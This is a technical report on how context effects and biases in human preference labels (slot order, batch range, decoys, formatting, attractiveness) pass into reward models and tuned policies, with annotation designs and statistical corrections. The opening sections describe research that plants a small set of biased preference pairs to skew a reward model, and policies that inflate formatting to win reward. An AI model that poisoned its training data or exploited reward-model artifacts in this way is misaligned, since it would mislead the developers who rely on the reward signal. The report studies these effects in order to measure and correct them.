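In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) added a consistent bias to preference data, unlike random flips, which favour no particular kind of response. They started with comparisons from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled, and removed every pair in which a response contained the format they were studying (bold text or lists). They then added a few pairs consisting of a response with that format and the same response without it, always marking the formatted version as preferred.

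They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on these mixtures and tested each format on 200 pairs that differed only in that format. An unbiased model would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Formatted version preferred, bold | Formatted version preferred, lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
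| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The 0.70% mixture contained at most about 500 added pairs, but this small number understates the strength of the training signal. Zhang and colleagues had removed all other examples of the format, so the added pairs were the only direct evidence about it. Their labels all agreed, and the two responses in each pair differed only in format.

An order effect might instead produce a lean of 53% to 47%, spread over thousands of pairs that differ in many ways at once. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a consistent preference from very few examples, but not how many labels it needs to learn a weak one. The experiment's percentages also can't go into the formula e^(Δ/β), because they measure how often the formatted version scored higher, not by how much.

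Ordinary human labels tend to favour such features. Zhang and colleagues found that in a set of Chatbot Arena votes, 38.8% of preferred responses contained a list, compared with 31.7% of rejected ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that annotators of a widely used training set chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when the other was unstructured. Neither figure isolates the effect of format, since better answers may also be better organised.

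Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to tune policies. They had Llama 3 8B write five answers to each prompt and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Bold text and lists became more common with all four reward models, including the one trained without any added pairs. That model scored the answer with a list higher in only 51% of matched pairs, so a direct bias toward lists can't explain much of the increase. A likelier explanation is the covariance rule, under which a feature spreads if it tends to occur in high-scoring answers.

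The increase was larger when the policy generated new answers during training for the reward model to score, as in repeated rounds of DPO or reinforcement learning. The first round of repeated DPO, on 20,000 prompts, added about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more. Developers who train this way have more reason to check the reward model for artifacts first. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples of the same tendency in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, whose answers became longer and had more bold text and paragraphs after DPO on a reward model's labels.

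### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) followed one bias through human rankings, reward models and generated images. They asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four and told them that AI had generated every image, although two in each set were photographs. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated each face for attractiveness from 0 to 100.

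The analysis compared only the two photographs in each set, so flaws in AI images couldn't affect it. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether the question was about quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006), though the tendency was weaker for quality (p = 0.028). However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings.

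Mannering and colleagues also used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, a chess scoring system in which a larger lead means a higher expected win rate. They matched unattractive photographs against attractive AI faces, with average attractiveness ratings of 34 and 68. The AI faces led by 124 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The lead was 131 points among people asked about aesthetic preference and 117 among those asked about quality, so asking about quality reduced it only slightly. When the photographs were more attractive, with an average rating of 64 against 54 for the AI faces, the photographs led by 12 points. The researchers chose these match-ups to show what could happen, not to estimate the error in any real leaderboard.

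Next, they tested reward models for images. They used software to edit 100 faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, and correlated the strength of each edit with each model's score. In four of the five models trained on human preferences, attractiveness had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes, between 0.49 and 0.68. Attractiveness was not among the top five for either of two comparison models trained without human preferences. The edits may have changed more than attractiveness, but one of the four models also gave higher scores to more attractive faces in unedited photographs, with a correlation of 0.35.

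The fifth model, ImageReward, had a weaker correlation of 0.30. Its annotators had instructions to judge the image's fidelity, its harmlessness and how well it matched the prompt, with less emphasis on personal taste. The weaker correlation is consistent with the effect of wording in the ranking study, but ImageReward's data collection differed in other ways too, as its annotators also wrote descriptions and gave numerical ratings before ranking.

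Finally, Mannering and colleagues used one of the biased reward models to steer image generators given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With the generator PixArt-α, the average attractiveness predicted by a separate model rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model's score also rose, although the images now contradicted the prompt. Two image models tuned on such rewards also produced more attractive faces as training went on.

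Attractiveness is a property of the image, so this is not a context effect. The study shows how much a bias in the labels can affect the trained model when the reward model's input contains the source of the bias. An order effect would meet that condition only if a style appeared more often in the favoured slot.

The wording effect is closer to this report's subject, because the same images received different rankings when the question changed. But nobody trained one reward model on the "quality" rankings and another on the "aesthetic preference" rankings, so the study doesn't show that the difference in wording affects the resulting model.

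### Order effects in people and models

If context effects in human labels left an imprint on tuned models, the models might show the same effects in their own choices. Order effects allow a direct comparison.

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) choose between résumés for a job or between paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four levels of quality, paired options from the same level, and showed each pair in both orders. All three models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, although they switched at different levels of quality.

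Koh and Hellström found a dependence on quality in people comparing music and colour patterns, although Yin and colleagues describe this dependence as unknown in human decisions. The effect in people runs in the opposite direction.

| Who is choosing | Two good options | Two poor options |
|---|---|---|
| People comparing music or colour patterns | Favour the second | Favour the first |
| Language models comparing résumés or paint colours | Favour the first | Favour the second |

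Hellström's sensation-weighting model can describe both rows. People behave as if the second item gets more weight, and the language models behave as if the first does.

The mismatch is some evidence, though not strong, that the models don't simply copy the human habit. The people heard or saw brief items one after the other, and nobody has checked whether they show the same pattern with résumés. Standard reward models and DPO also get no information about which slot each option was in, so they were unlikely to pass on a human order effect anyway.

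The models' order effects sometimes hid a preference between colours, rather than only breaking ties. At a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, each model chose the same position in at least 98% of the colour comparisons at each quality level. At a temperature of 1, where answers vary more, the models showed a significant preference for one colour in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and quality level. With three options, some models also favoured the middle one. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini chose it every time for colours of the second-lowest quality.

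Other tests found no consistent direction of position bias. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which language models chose between descriptions written by people and by AI. Across 27 runs with older models, the models chose the first option between 11% and 92% of the time. In the median run, position decided 40% of the items. GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day. Annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference favoured the second response only 53.3% of the time, so a similar lean in human labels could hardly explain effects this large and inconsistent.

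A standard reward model can acquire a position bias when a prompt lists several answer options and the response picks one, because the option's position is in the text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found this kind of bias in strong reward models and warns that policies could learn it. This bias concerns the order of options in the prompt, not the order in which an annotator saw two responses.

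### Decoys before and after tuning

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested models for the attraction effect using products described by price and a quality rating, much like Huber and colleagues' beers. They also tested for the certainty effect, people's tendency to take a sure win over a gamble that is worth more on average. A score of 0.20 means the model chose the target 20 percentage points more often in the condition where people would be expected to favour it. A negative score means the model chose the target less often in that condition.

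| Model before and after tuning | Decoy for the expensive product | Decoy for the cheaper product | Certainty effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and text-davinci-003 | −0.15 → −0.02 | −0.17 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.67 |
| T5 and Flan-T5 | 0.02 → −0.18 | −0.15 → 0.20 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B and its Instruct version | 0.03 → 0.24 | −0.05 → −0.03 | 0.03 → 0.29 |

Tuning moved five of the six decoy scores in the human direction, but only three of the tuned models' scores were positive. The certainty effect rose in all three families.

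Preference labels can't explain every increase, because Flan-T5's instruction tuning used none. Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. The comparison is also less reliable because the researchers mostly read the tuned models' choices from generated text, but inferred the untuned models' choices from the probabilities of candidate answers.

### Pretraining or tuning

A tuned model may have picked up a bias in pretraining, before any annotator saw its responses. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, which includes many human judgments.

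Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether models' cognitive biases come from pretraining or finetuning. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. They could then infer the source of the biases by checking whether results were more similar among models with the same pretraining or among models with the same tuning data.

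The pretrained model mattered more than the tuning data. The researchers rated each way of grouping the models by its silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly separate. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Other measures and a check with Llama 2 and Mistral supported the same conclusion. But a score of 0.104 still means considerable overlap, so the pretrained model leaves much of the pattern unexplained. Individual biases also varied noticeably with the random seed, so comparing a model before and after a single training run gives only weak evidence of an imprint.

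This experiment swapped instruction data, not preference labels. Two studies of the open Olmo models, whose developers release a copy from each stage of training, give some idea of what preference tuning adds. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the total proportion of bias in Olmo 3 7B roughly doubled during instruction tuning, to 35.8%. DPO, the preference-tuning stage, raised it by about 10 percentage points, to 46.2%, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check raised it further, to 51.5%.

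*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) comes closer to identifying preference data as a cause. In the chat version of OLMo 3.1 32B, a preference for harmless options was flat through instruction tuning and jumped at DPO. A version trained for reasoning went through the same stages, but its preference stayed near the starting level. The chat version's preference pairs consisted of answers to users, while the reasoning version's consisted of work by a strong and a weak reasoner. The content of the pairs therefore seems to matter more than DPO itself. The two versions differ in other ways, though, and developers usually want preference data to teach harmlessness.

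### The missing experiment

To test directly whether context effects pass from labels to a model, researchers could train the model on labels that contain an order, range or comparison-set effect measured in people, then look for the predicted change in the policy. No such experiment appears to have been published.

The closest experiment is in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which uses two data sets designed to elicit cognitive bias. The method changes how strongly training relies on each comparison, and the tuned model then chooses unbiased responses more often. But its test pairs contrast a response that exhibits a bias with one that doesn't, so the bias is in the text, as with lists and attractive faces, rather than in how annotators saw the responses.

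The missing experiment on order effects would be fairly simple. A developer takes pairs of equally good responses, one formal and one casual, and randomly assigns annotators to a group that always sees the formal response first or a group that always sees it second. The developer then tunes a separate policy on each group's labels, keeping everything else the same, and counts how often each policy writes formally.

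If the second slot adds 0.131 in log-odds and the model writes formally half the time before tuning, the formulas in the previous section predict that the two ideal policies would write formally 53% and 47% of the time at β = 1, and 79% and 21% at β = 0.1. If both trained policies stayed close to 50% at β = 0.1, the calculation would have overstated the danger.

About 1,000 labels per group would be enough to detect the difference between the two sets of labels (0.26, with a margin of error of 0.18). A reward model might need many more to learn that difference, and each set would need several training runs with different random seeds. The same design would work for range effects, using wide and narrow batches instead of the two orders, and for comparison-set effects, using two different third responses.

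## Designing the collection so that artifacts cancel or become visible

Developers can collect labels more carefully before anyone runs the missing experiment. Two of the four steps below require no extra labels, and the other two use about a quarter of the budget in the plan at the end of this section.

### Step 1: randomize the slot and store it

For each judgment, the software should choose at random which response goes on the left, regardless of which model wrote it. This takes a line of code and removes the worst slot artifact, in which one model's style gains from always appearing in the favoured slot.

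The order of the two responses should be randomized as the last step before a pair is displayed. Otherwise a later script can undo the randomization, for example by listing the response with the higher predicted score first. Chance imbalances are negligible over thousands of labels, but if a source has only a few dozen pairs, its responses should appear on each side exactly half the time.

The data set must record the position in which the annotator saw each response. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that, with positions randomized, people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. Three AI judges favoured it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The figure for people is evidence against position bias only if the responses were shuffled before people chose. Shuffling them afterwards gives about 50%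 even if the annotators were biased, and the bias can't be detected once the original positions are lost.

Separate ratings offer a partial check when nobody randomized the slots. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 annotators from a graduate course judged 720 pairs, preferring response A in 43% of judgments and B in 37%. They also rated each response alone, and gave the top mark to 23% of the A responses and 16% of the B responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the A responses were better. This is stronger evidence than the ratings in HelpSteer2-Preference, because someone who sees one response at a time can't favour a slot, but the difference in quality could still mask a small order effect.

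### Step 2: repeat some pairs with the slots swapped

Randomizing cancels a slot habit without showing how large it is. To measure it, a developer needs enough judgments to tell a small lean from chance. Suppose the aim is to detect a 52.5% preference for one slot, an order effect of 0.1 in log-odds on evenly matched pairs. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect, the required number is

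n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.525 × 0.475)]² / (0.525 − 0.5)² ≈ 3,140

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. Halving a preference's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 780 judgments, while detecting a 51% preference takes 19,600.

These figures assume that every pair is a toss-up. Clear pairs hide the slot effect, but less so with swapped repeats. For an order effect of 0.1, the totals are:

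| True gap between the responses | Labels needed, each pair judged once | Labels needed, each pair judged in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,140 | 3,140 |
| 1 | 5,100 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 17,800 | 7,500 |

Repeating a pair uses a label that could have gone to a new pair, although both labels can still go into training. The repeat should come in a later session.

The calculation also assumes independent judgments, but labels from the same person are correlated. If each annotator gives 100 labels and any two of that person's slot choices have a correlation of 0.01, the number of judgments required grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.01, from 3,140 to about 6,200. Uneven workloads increase it further. *DEAR* (Plohotnuk, Panshin and colleagues, 2025) collected comparisons of photo styles from 13,648 people, and the most active 20% supplied 60% of the data. The average label therefore came from someone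 with at least twice the average workload. With the same imbalance and an average of 100 labels per person, the requirement would rise to at least 9,400. Capping the number of labels per person is an easy way to limit this increase.

### Step 3: give each annotator a separate sequence

The software should shuffle the pairs separately for each annotator and store the order. This requires no extra labels, and it turns carry-over between pairs into noise, whereas a shared order would make it a systematic artifact. The stored order also lets the developer fit the carry-over terms described earlier.

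A random order will sometimes put several pairs about the same subject in a row. Since carry-over was stronger between similar items, it makes sense to forbid consecutive pairs with the same prompt or topic. Plohotnuk and colleagues' interface showed six pairs on a page, so an annotator could see a pair's neighbours before judging it. A developer who uses such a layout should shuffle which pairs share a page and record the whole page.

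### Step 4: mix the batches and add anchors

Each batch should contain the same mix of prompts, sources and quality levels. If the old policy's responses fill one batch and the new policy's another, any range effect will look like a difference between the policies. Mixing gives every pair the same context, although the range effect remains. The main drawback is that responses from the new policy have to wait until the other material is ready.

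Mixing also reduces precision, since listeners were better at telling similar speech systems apart when the range was narrow. A developer who wants to separate two strong policies may prefer a narrow batch, provided nobody compares the gaps between policies in that batch with those from a wider one.

Anchor items are fixed pairs that appear in every batch, with their slots randomized like those of any other pair. If the share of raters choosing response A on an anchor moves from 50% to 60% between batches, something other than the responses has changed. The most sensitive anchors are trade-offs like P against Q in the range example. The developer can pool these anchors and track how often raters choose the more accurate response. A few anchors in which one response has an obvious flaw check whether raters are paying attention.

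Plohotnuk and colleagues used a different kind of control. They placed a pair of nearly identical images on every page to find careless voters, since anyone who keeps preferring the left image in these pairs is probably not looking. Controls at that rate take up roughly one judgment in seven, which adds a lot of reading when the texts are long. Anchors also become part of the context they are used to monitor, so the developer should keep their number constant across batches and show each one to an annotator only once.

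For this to be useful later, the developer has to store each label with the other responses in the batch, their sources, any independent quality ratings, and the wording of the question.

### What counterbalancing leaves in place

Counterbalancing means showing each pair, or each kind of pair, equally often in both orders. It cancels a constant habit of favoring one position, although the gap still shrinks slightly, as calculated earlier. It has no effect on influences that stay with a response when it changes sides.

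In the range example, the narrow batch moved the log-odds of P over Q by 1.5. If the left slot also adds 0.131, swapping the slots removes the 0.131 but leaves the 1.5. Swapping also leaves the effect of a decoy, which favours its target in every order. Designers can address these effects by varying the batch or the third response, as in the range and comparison-set tests.

Balanced orders don't guarantee better labels either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested AI judges that picked a score from a five-point list, and rotated the scores through the list positions, which evened out the position bias. Compared with a fixed order, rotation detectably raised agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 tests and never detectably lowered it. The gains came mainly from the judges with the strongest bias.

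### Judging responses side by side or alone

Showing a pair in both orders still presents the two responses together, and that alone can change which one people prefer. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999), Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues describe a 1992 study about settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people saw the two together, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher.

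*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) explains such reversals by how hard each attribute is to judge alone. In one experiment, 112 students said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a fictitious computer language, with a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs, with an average of 4.9. Few students could tell whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw the 10, but they knew what a 4.9 meant. Experience therefore counted for more when students saw both candidates.

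| Who judged the candidates | Salary for the experienced candidate | Salary for the candidate with better grades |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw only one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

In the original study, the gap among students who saw both candidates was not significant (p = 0.1). In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a larger replication, people who saw one candidate again clearly favoured better grades (a difference of 0.47 standard deviations), while those who saw both had no clear favourite (0.05). Seeing both candidates changed how much each attribute counted but didn't reverse the preference.

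Other studies did find full reversals. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, people who saw only the low-overhead charity gave about 60% more than people who saw only the more effective one. People who saw both gave three times as much to the more effective charity as to the other.

Chatbot users mostly see one response, while annotators usually see two. By Hsee's reasoning, annotators who compare pairs should give extra weight to qualities that are hard to judge alone, such as whether an explanation has left something out. That may be an advantage, because a user would care about the omission but can't see it. Ratings of single responses may be closer to what users experience for qualities they notice immediately, such as an irritating tone. None of these experiments used chatbot responses, so the size of the shift is unknown.

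### Choosing a label format

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected human ratings of single responses and compared them with people's direct choices for 500 pairs. The two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs. Most of these disagreements were minor. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. They produced the same winner in 27%.

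Some of that disagreement comes from people rather than the formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev's design separates the two better because the same annotators used both formats. Their ratings and choices matched 60% of the time and pointed in opposite directions 12% of the time. Two different annotators who both made direct choices matched 59% of the time and contradicted each other 19% of the time. Working out how much of the 40% mismatch is due to the format would also require knowing how often people change their answers when they repeat the same task.

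Neither ratings nor direct choices were clearly more reliable. When Dsouza and Kovatchev derived preferences from ratings, two annotators agreed 54% of the time, compared with 59% for direct choices, and the difference almost disappeared after correcting for chance agreement. However, only about a quarter of the pairs that strongly divided annotators in one format also did so in the other.

| Format | Best use | Main weakness |
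|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Measuring slot habits | Turns ties into arbitrary clicks |
| Choice with ties | Collecting training labels on similar responses | The threshold for a tie can change with effort and with the batch |
| Graded strength | Separating close pairs from clear ones within a batch | "Slightly better" can mean different gaps in different batches |
| Separate ratings | Checking overall quality, or qualities that users notice without a comparison | Strongest exposure to range effects |
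| Ranking of several | Ordering many responses cheaply | Other responses can change the choice, and the resulting pairs aren't independent |

For most training data, a two-part question is a reasonable compromise. The annotator first chooses A, B or "about the same", and those who choose "about the same" are then asked which they would pick if they had to. The developer can leave these forced answers out of training but use them to measure how often annotators favor a response because of its position. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, about 20% of judgments were "no preference", and only those would need the extra click.

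Ranking several responses at once can take much less effort than comparing them in pairs. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, simulated ordering 1,000 texts by how biased they were. Three rounds of ranking lists of ten recovered the true order about as well as 24 rounds of paired comparisons (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.92). The rankings took an eighth of the effort, assuming that ranking ten texts takes as much effort as five comparisons. The simulated annotators made random errors and misjudged certain texts, but the other texts in a list never affected how they judged each one. People ranking ten long responses may be affected in this way. If a developer uses rankings, the software should randomize the position of every response. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked five responses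 at a time, and the share of first places ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on the position.

The final evaluation should use more than one format. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on AI ratings and another on AI choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks directly with a reference model's answers, the model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers individually, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. A developer who used only direct comparisons would have seen a large advantage for training on choices that did not appear in the individual ratings.

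### Choosing pairs for efficiency

Labels cost more than responses, so developers often generate many responses and pay people to compare only the most informative pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one label gives p(1 − p) of information about the gap between two responses' scores, where p is the chance of choosing response A. This is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.10 when the gap is 2. In Haak and Schaer's simulations, matching texts with similar scores consistently beat random matching.

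p(1 − p) also determines how easily context changes a label. A small push of g in log-odds shifts the share choosing A by about p(1 − p) × g. A push of 0.131 moves an even pair by 3.3 percentage points and a pair with a log-odds gap of 2 by 1.4. A rule that selects the most informative pairs will therefore also select the pairs where context changes the most labels. If annotators use the slot only to break ties, an even larger share of the changed labels will be in these pairs.

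Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs by a different rule. They prove that a policy trained with DPO gets closest to the ideal one when the labelled pairs cover the features that matter most to the policy. Their method favours pairs whose responses differ in those features over near-copies. In one test, they used it to choose half of 160,800 existing pairs. According to an AI judge, the resulting model beat one trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs.

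Avoiding near-identical pairs should reduce the number of labels determined by position. But responses that differ in many features often force raters to trade one quality against another, and range effects are most dangerous in these comparisons. Han and colleagues account for neither problem, since they assume that each label depends only on the gap between the two rewards, and they don't discuss context effects among their limitations. *DIAL* (2026) removes order effects from AI judges' preferences and supplements those preferences with human comparisons, but leaves cost-aware selection of the human comparisons to future work.

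Until someone combines the two, a developer can take some simple precautions. The software should assign slots after selecting the pairs, and store each pair's probability of selection. A random sample of pairs should bypass the selection rule, so the developer can check whether context effects are larger among the selected pairs. Using uncorrected labels from earlier rounds to select new pairs is also risky, because an artifact that makes two responses look equal will lead the software to collect more labels for them.

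### A plan for 10,000 labels

Suppose 100 annotators give 100 labels each. The developer randomly assigns half of the annotators to each of two batches with the same planned mix of material.

| Use | Labels | Per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs chosen for efficiency | 6,000 | 60 |
| New pairs chosen at random | 1,400 | 14 |
| Repeats of new pairs in swapped order | 1,600 | 16 |
| Anchors that set accuracy against style | 1,000 | 10 |

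The 1,600 repeats and their original labels make 3,200 judgments, just over the 3,140 needed for evenly matched pairs. With a typical gap of 1, annotators would choose the same slot both times in about 630 of the repeated pairs, which gives a margin of error of 0.08 for the order effect. That is small enough to distinguish an order effect like the one in HelpSteer2-Preference from zero. Sixteen repeats per person will also reveal anyone who always clicks the same side. Half the repeats should come from the randomly chosen pairs, to show whether selection makes the order effect larger.

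The anchors provide 500 labels in each batch. If annotators split about evenly on them, the margin of error for a shift between batches is 0.25, which is small enough to reveal a shift as large as the 0.56 in the contract experiment but could miss one of 0.2. Because the batches have the same mix, the anchors here serve only to check for unexpected differences. Measuring a range effect would take the separate test described earlier. As in the other tests, the final margins should come from resampling whole annotators.

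Checking for an order effect uses up less training data than the table suggests, because the developer can train on the repeats as well as the new pairs, for a total of 9,000 usable labels. Han and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the trained policy's shortfall from the ideal is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels. With 9,000 labels instead of 10,000, the shortfall would be about 11% larger. If annotators remembered every repeated pair and the repeats added nothing, it would be 35% larger. A developer who finds little order effect in this round can replace most of the repeats with new pairs in the next, keeping a few in case the effect changes with the quality of the responses.

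## Correcting labels already collected

Many developers have labels collected without planning for context effects. How much they can correct depends on what was recorded with each label. A record of which slot each response appeared in allows the simplest correction. Annotator identities, timestamps, batches and repeated pairs allow other corrections, which rest on stronger assumptions. Developers who have only the text and the labels have to guess which labels are unreliable.

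### Fitting an order term to unbalanced data

Suppose a developer compared a new model with an old one 10,000 times and showed the new model's response second in 80% of the comparisons. The two models are equally good, but the second slot adds 0.2 to a response's log-odds of being chosen.

| New model's slot | Comparisons | Wins for the new model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 8,000 | 4,399 | 55% |
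| First | 2,000 | 900 | 45% |
| Both | 10,000 | 5,299 | 53% |

A plain Bradley-Terry fit uses only the last row and gives the new model a lead of 0.12. At β = 0.1, that lead would multiply the ideal policy's odds of writing like the new model by 3.3.

A fit with an order term uses the first two rows separately. The new model's log-odds of winning are 0.2 in the second slot and −0.2 in the first, so the order effect is 0.2 and the quality gap is 0. The fit therefore gives the new model a 50% chance of winning.

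Ordinary regression software can fit the order term for any number of sources. In a baseball example from the software guide *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the order term is home advantage, which adds 0.30 to a team's log-odds of winning. Including it raises the score of the strongest team, Milwaukee, from 1.58 to 1.62 relative to the weakest. Milwaukee hosted each rival six or seven times, so the schedule was probably close to balanced and there was little bias to remove. Leaving out the order term shrinks the gaps between scores even when the schedule is balanced, and the small rise is about enough to undo that shrinkage.

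The same term fits into the reward-model loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) + g·s )

where s is 1 if the annotator chose the second response and −1 if the annotator chose the first. In DPO, g·s goes in the same place. After training, the developer drops the term and keeps the scores. It is safer to estimate g beforehand and hold it fixed, because a reward model that memorises single labels leaves nothing for g to explain.

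Imbalance reduces precision even after the correction. If a share q of one source's responses appeared in the second slot, estimating the gap from n labels is about as precise as estimating it from 4q(1 − q)n balanced ones.

| Share in one slot | Balanced labels worth as much as 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 |
| 80% | 6,400 |
| 95% | 1,900 |
| 99% | 400 |
| 100% | 0 |

The correction also assumes that the slot was unrelated to the quality of the individual response. If a script tended to put the new model's better answers second, the order term will absorb some of their quality, and the fit will underestimate the new model's quality.

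### Order effects that vary with strength

Koh's listeners favoured the second of two good excerpts and the first of two bad ones, so a single g can miss an order effect entirely. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) lets the effect vary with the average strength of the pair. It uses data from 24,888 games in 14 US Open chess tournaments, where the order effect is the advantage of playing white.

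Glickman halves the order parameter inside the formula, so the published estimate of 0.363 is 0.18 in the units used here. Among games that don't end in a draw, white wins 54.5% between two average players and 55.4% between two strong players, whose scores are 2 above average. The 95% interval for this difference has a lower bound of zero.

Glickman compared six versions, and the one in which white's advantage varies fits best. But the ranking is hard to trust, because a version with no advantage for white fits better than one with a constant advantage, even though white's advantage is clearly above zero. The estimate also suggests that the variation is small in chess. It could still be large for preference labels, where the experiments on music and colour patterns found that the effect reversed direction.

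This model requires a measure of the pair's overall strength. Chess players face many opponents, which puts all of them on one scale. Chatbots on a public leaderboard are also compared with many others, so the pair's average score can serve as the measure. Responses to different prompts are never compared with each other, so the developer still needs separate ratings for them.

### Order effects that vary between annotators

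If the data identify the annotators, each can have a separate order effect. Xu and colleagues, whose image-quality data included people who clicked left every time, model an answer as

answer = (θ₁ + δ₁) − (θ₂ + δ₂) + γ + error

The answer is coded as 1 if the annotator chooses the first item and −1 if they choose the second. θ is an item's score shared by all annotators, δ is how far this annotator's taste departs from that score, and γ is this annotator's order effect. For an evenly matched pair, a γ of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the first item from 50% to 55%.

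With hundreds of annotators, there are far too many δ and γ values to estimate freely. The fitting procedure therefore starts with all of them at zero and gradually allows them to become nonzero, beginning with the annotators who differ most from the rest over the most comparisons. It stops when the model best predicts held-out comparisons.

The personal terms reduced the prediction error by 37% for image quality, 22% for judgments of people's ages and 12% for the appeal of universities. These figures combine the effects of taste and position, so they don't show how much the order terms contributed.

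The method can also flag people who have done nothing odd. One of the ten most position-biased annotators in the university data clicked left 253 times and right 324 times. Among 340 annotators, chance alone would produce about one imbalance that strong.

A log-odds version adds a personal term gᵤ to the shared g and shrinks gᵤ towards zero when there is little evidence. With 100 labels on even pairs, one annotator's order effect has a standard error of 0.2. If the true effects also have a standard deviation of 0.2 across annotators, the best estimate is half the raw estimate. No adjustment can help with an annotator who clicked left 96 times out of 96, and the developer should drop those labels because they contain no information about the images.

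### Correcting a sequence of ratings

Timestamps show what each person had judged before each label. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) offers a correction for ratings from judges who score items one at a time and can't revise earlier scores, as in figure skating.

They assume that a judge knows only how the current item compares with those already seen. If it ranks r-th from the bottom among the first t items, its score is

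score = r / (t + 1) + random error

The first item always gets about ½, because the judge has nothing to compare it with. Wang and Pananjady prove that this is also the best strategy for a judge who wants to report each item's final standing as accurately as possible and knows nothing about the items still to come.

Suppose five items arrive with true ranks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, where 5 is best. Their scores are 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.33. The last item is better than the first but gets a lower score because it followed three better ones.

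The correction rebuilds the ranking one item at a time. For the t-th score, it finds the rank r for which r / (t + 1) is closest to the score, then inserts the item at that rank among the earlier items. The first four items go in ascending order. The last score, 0.33, is about 2/6, so the fifth item correctly goes second from the bottom. Without random error, the method always recovers the true ranking. With error, the average mistake in rank grows in proportion to the error, and no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

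Wang and Pananjady tested the model on online workers who judged the sizes of circles. Fifty workers saw five circles in the order above, and 40 scored the last one no higher than the first or otherwise got the comparison wrong. Of the 25 who remembered that the last circle was larger, 16 still gave scores that contradicted their memory.

The correction improved the rankings in that experiment. In another, where large circles followed either small or equally large ones, it helped only after Wang and Pananjady accounted for prior knowledge by assuming each worker had already seen five or ten items. In a third, which covered every possible order of five circles across 240 workers, the raw scores did better and the method over-corrected. The correction therefore seems most useful for unlucky sequences, and a developer who gave each annotator a separate random sequence may do better without it.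 Wang and Pananjady recommend using it alongside the raw scores to flag cases for review.

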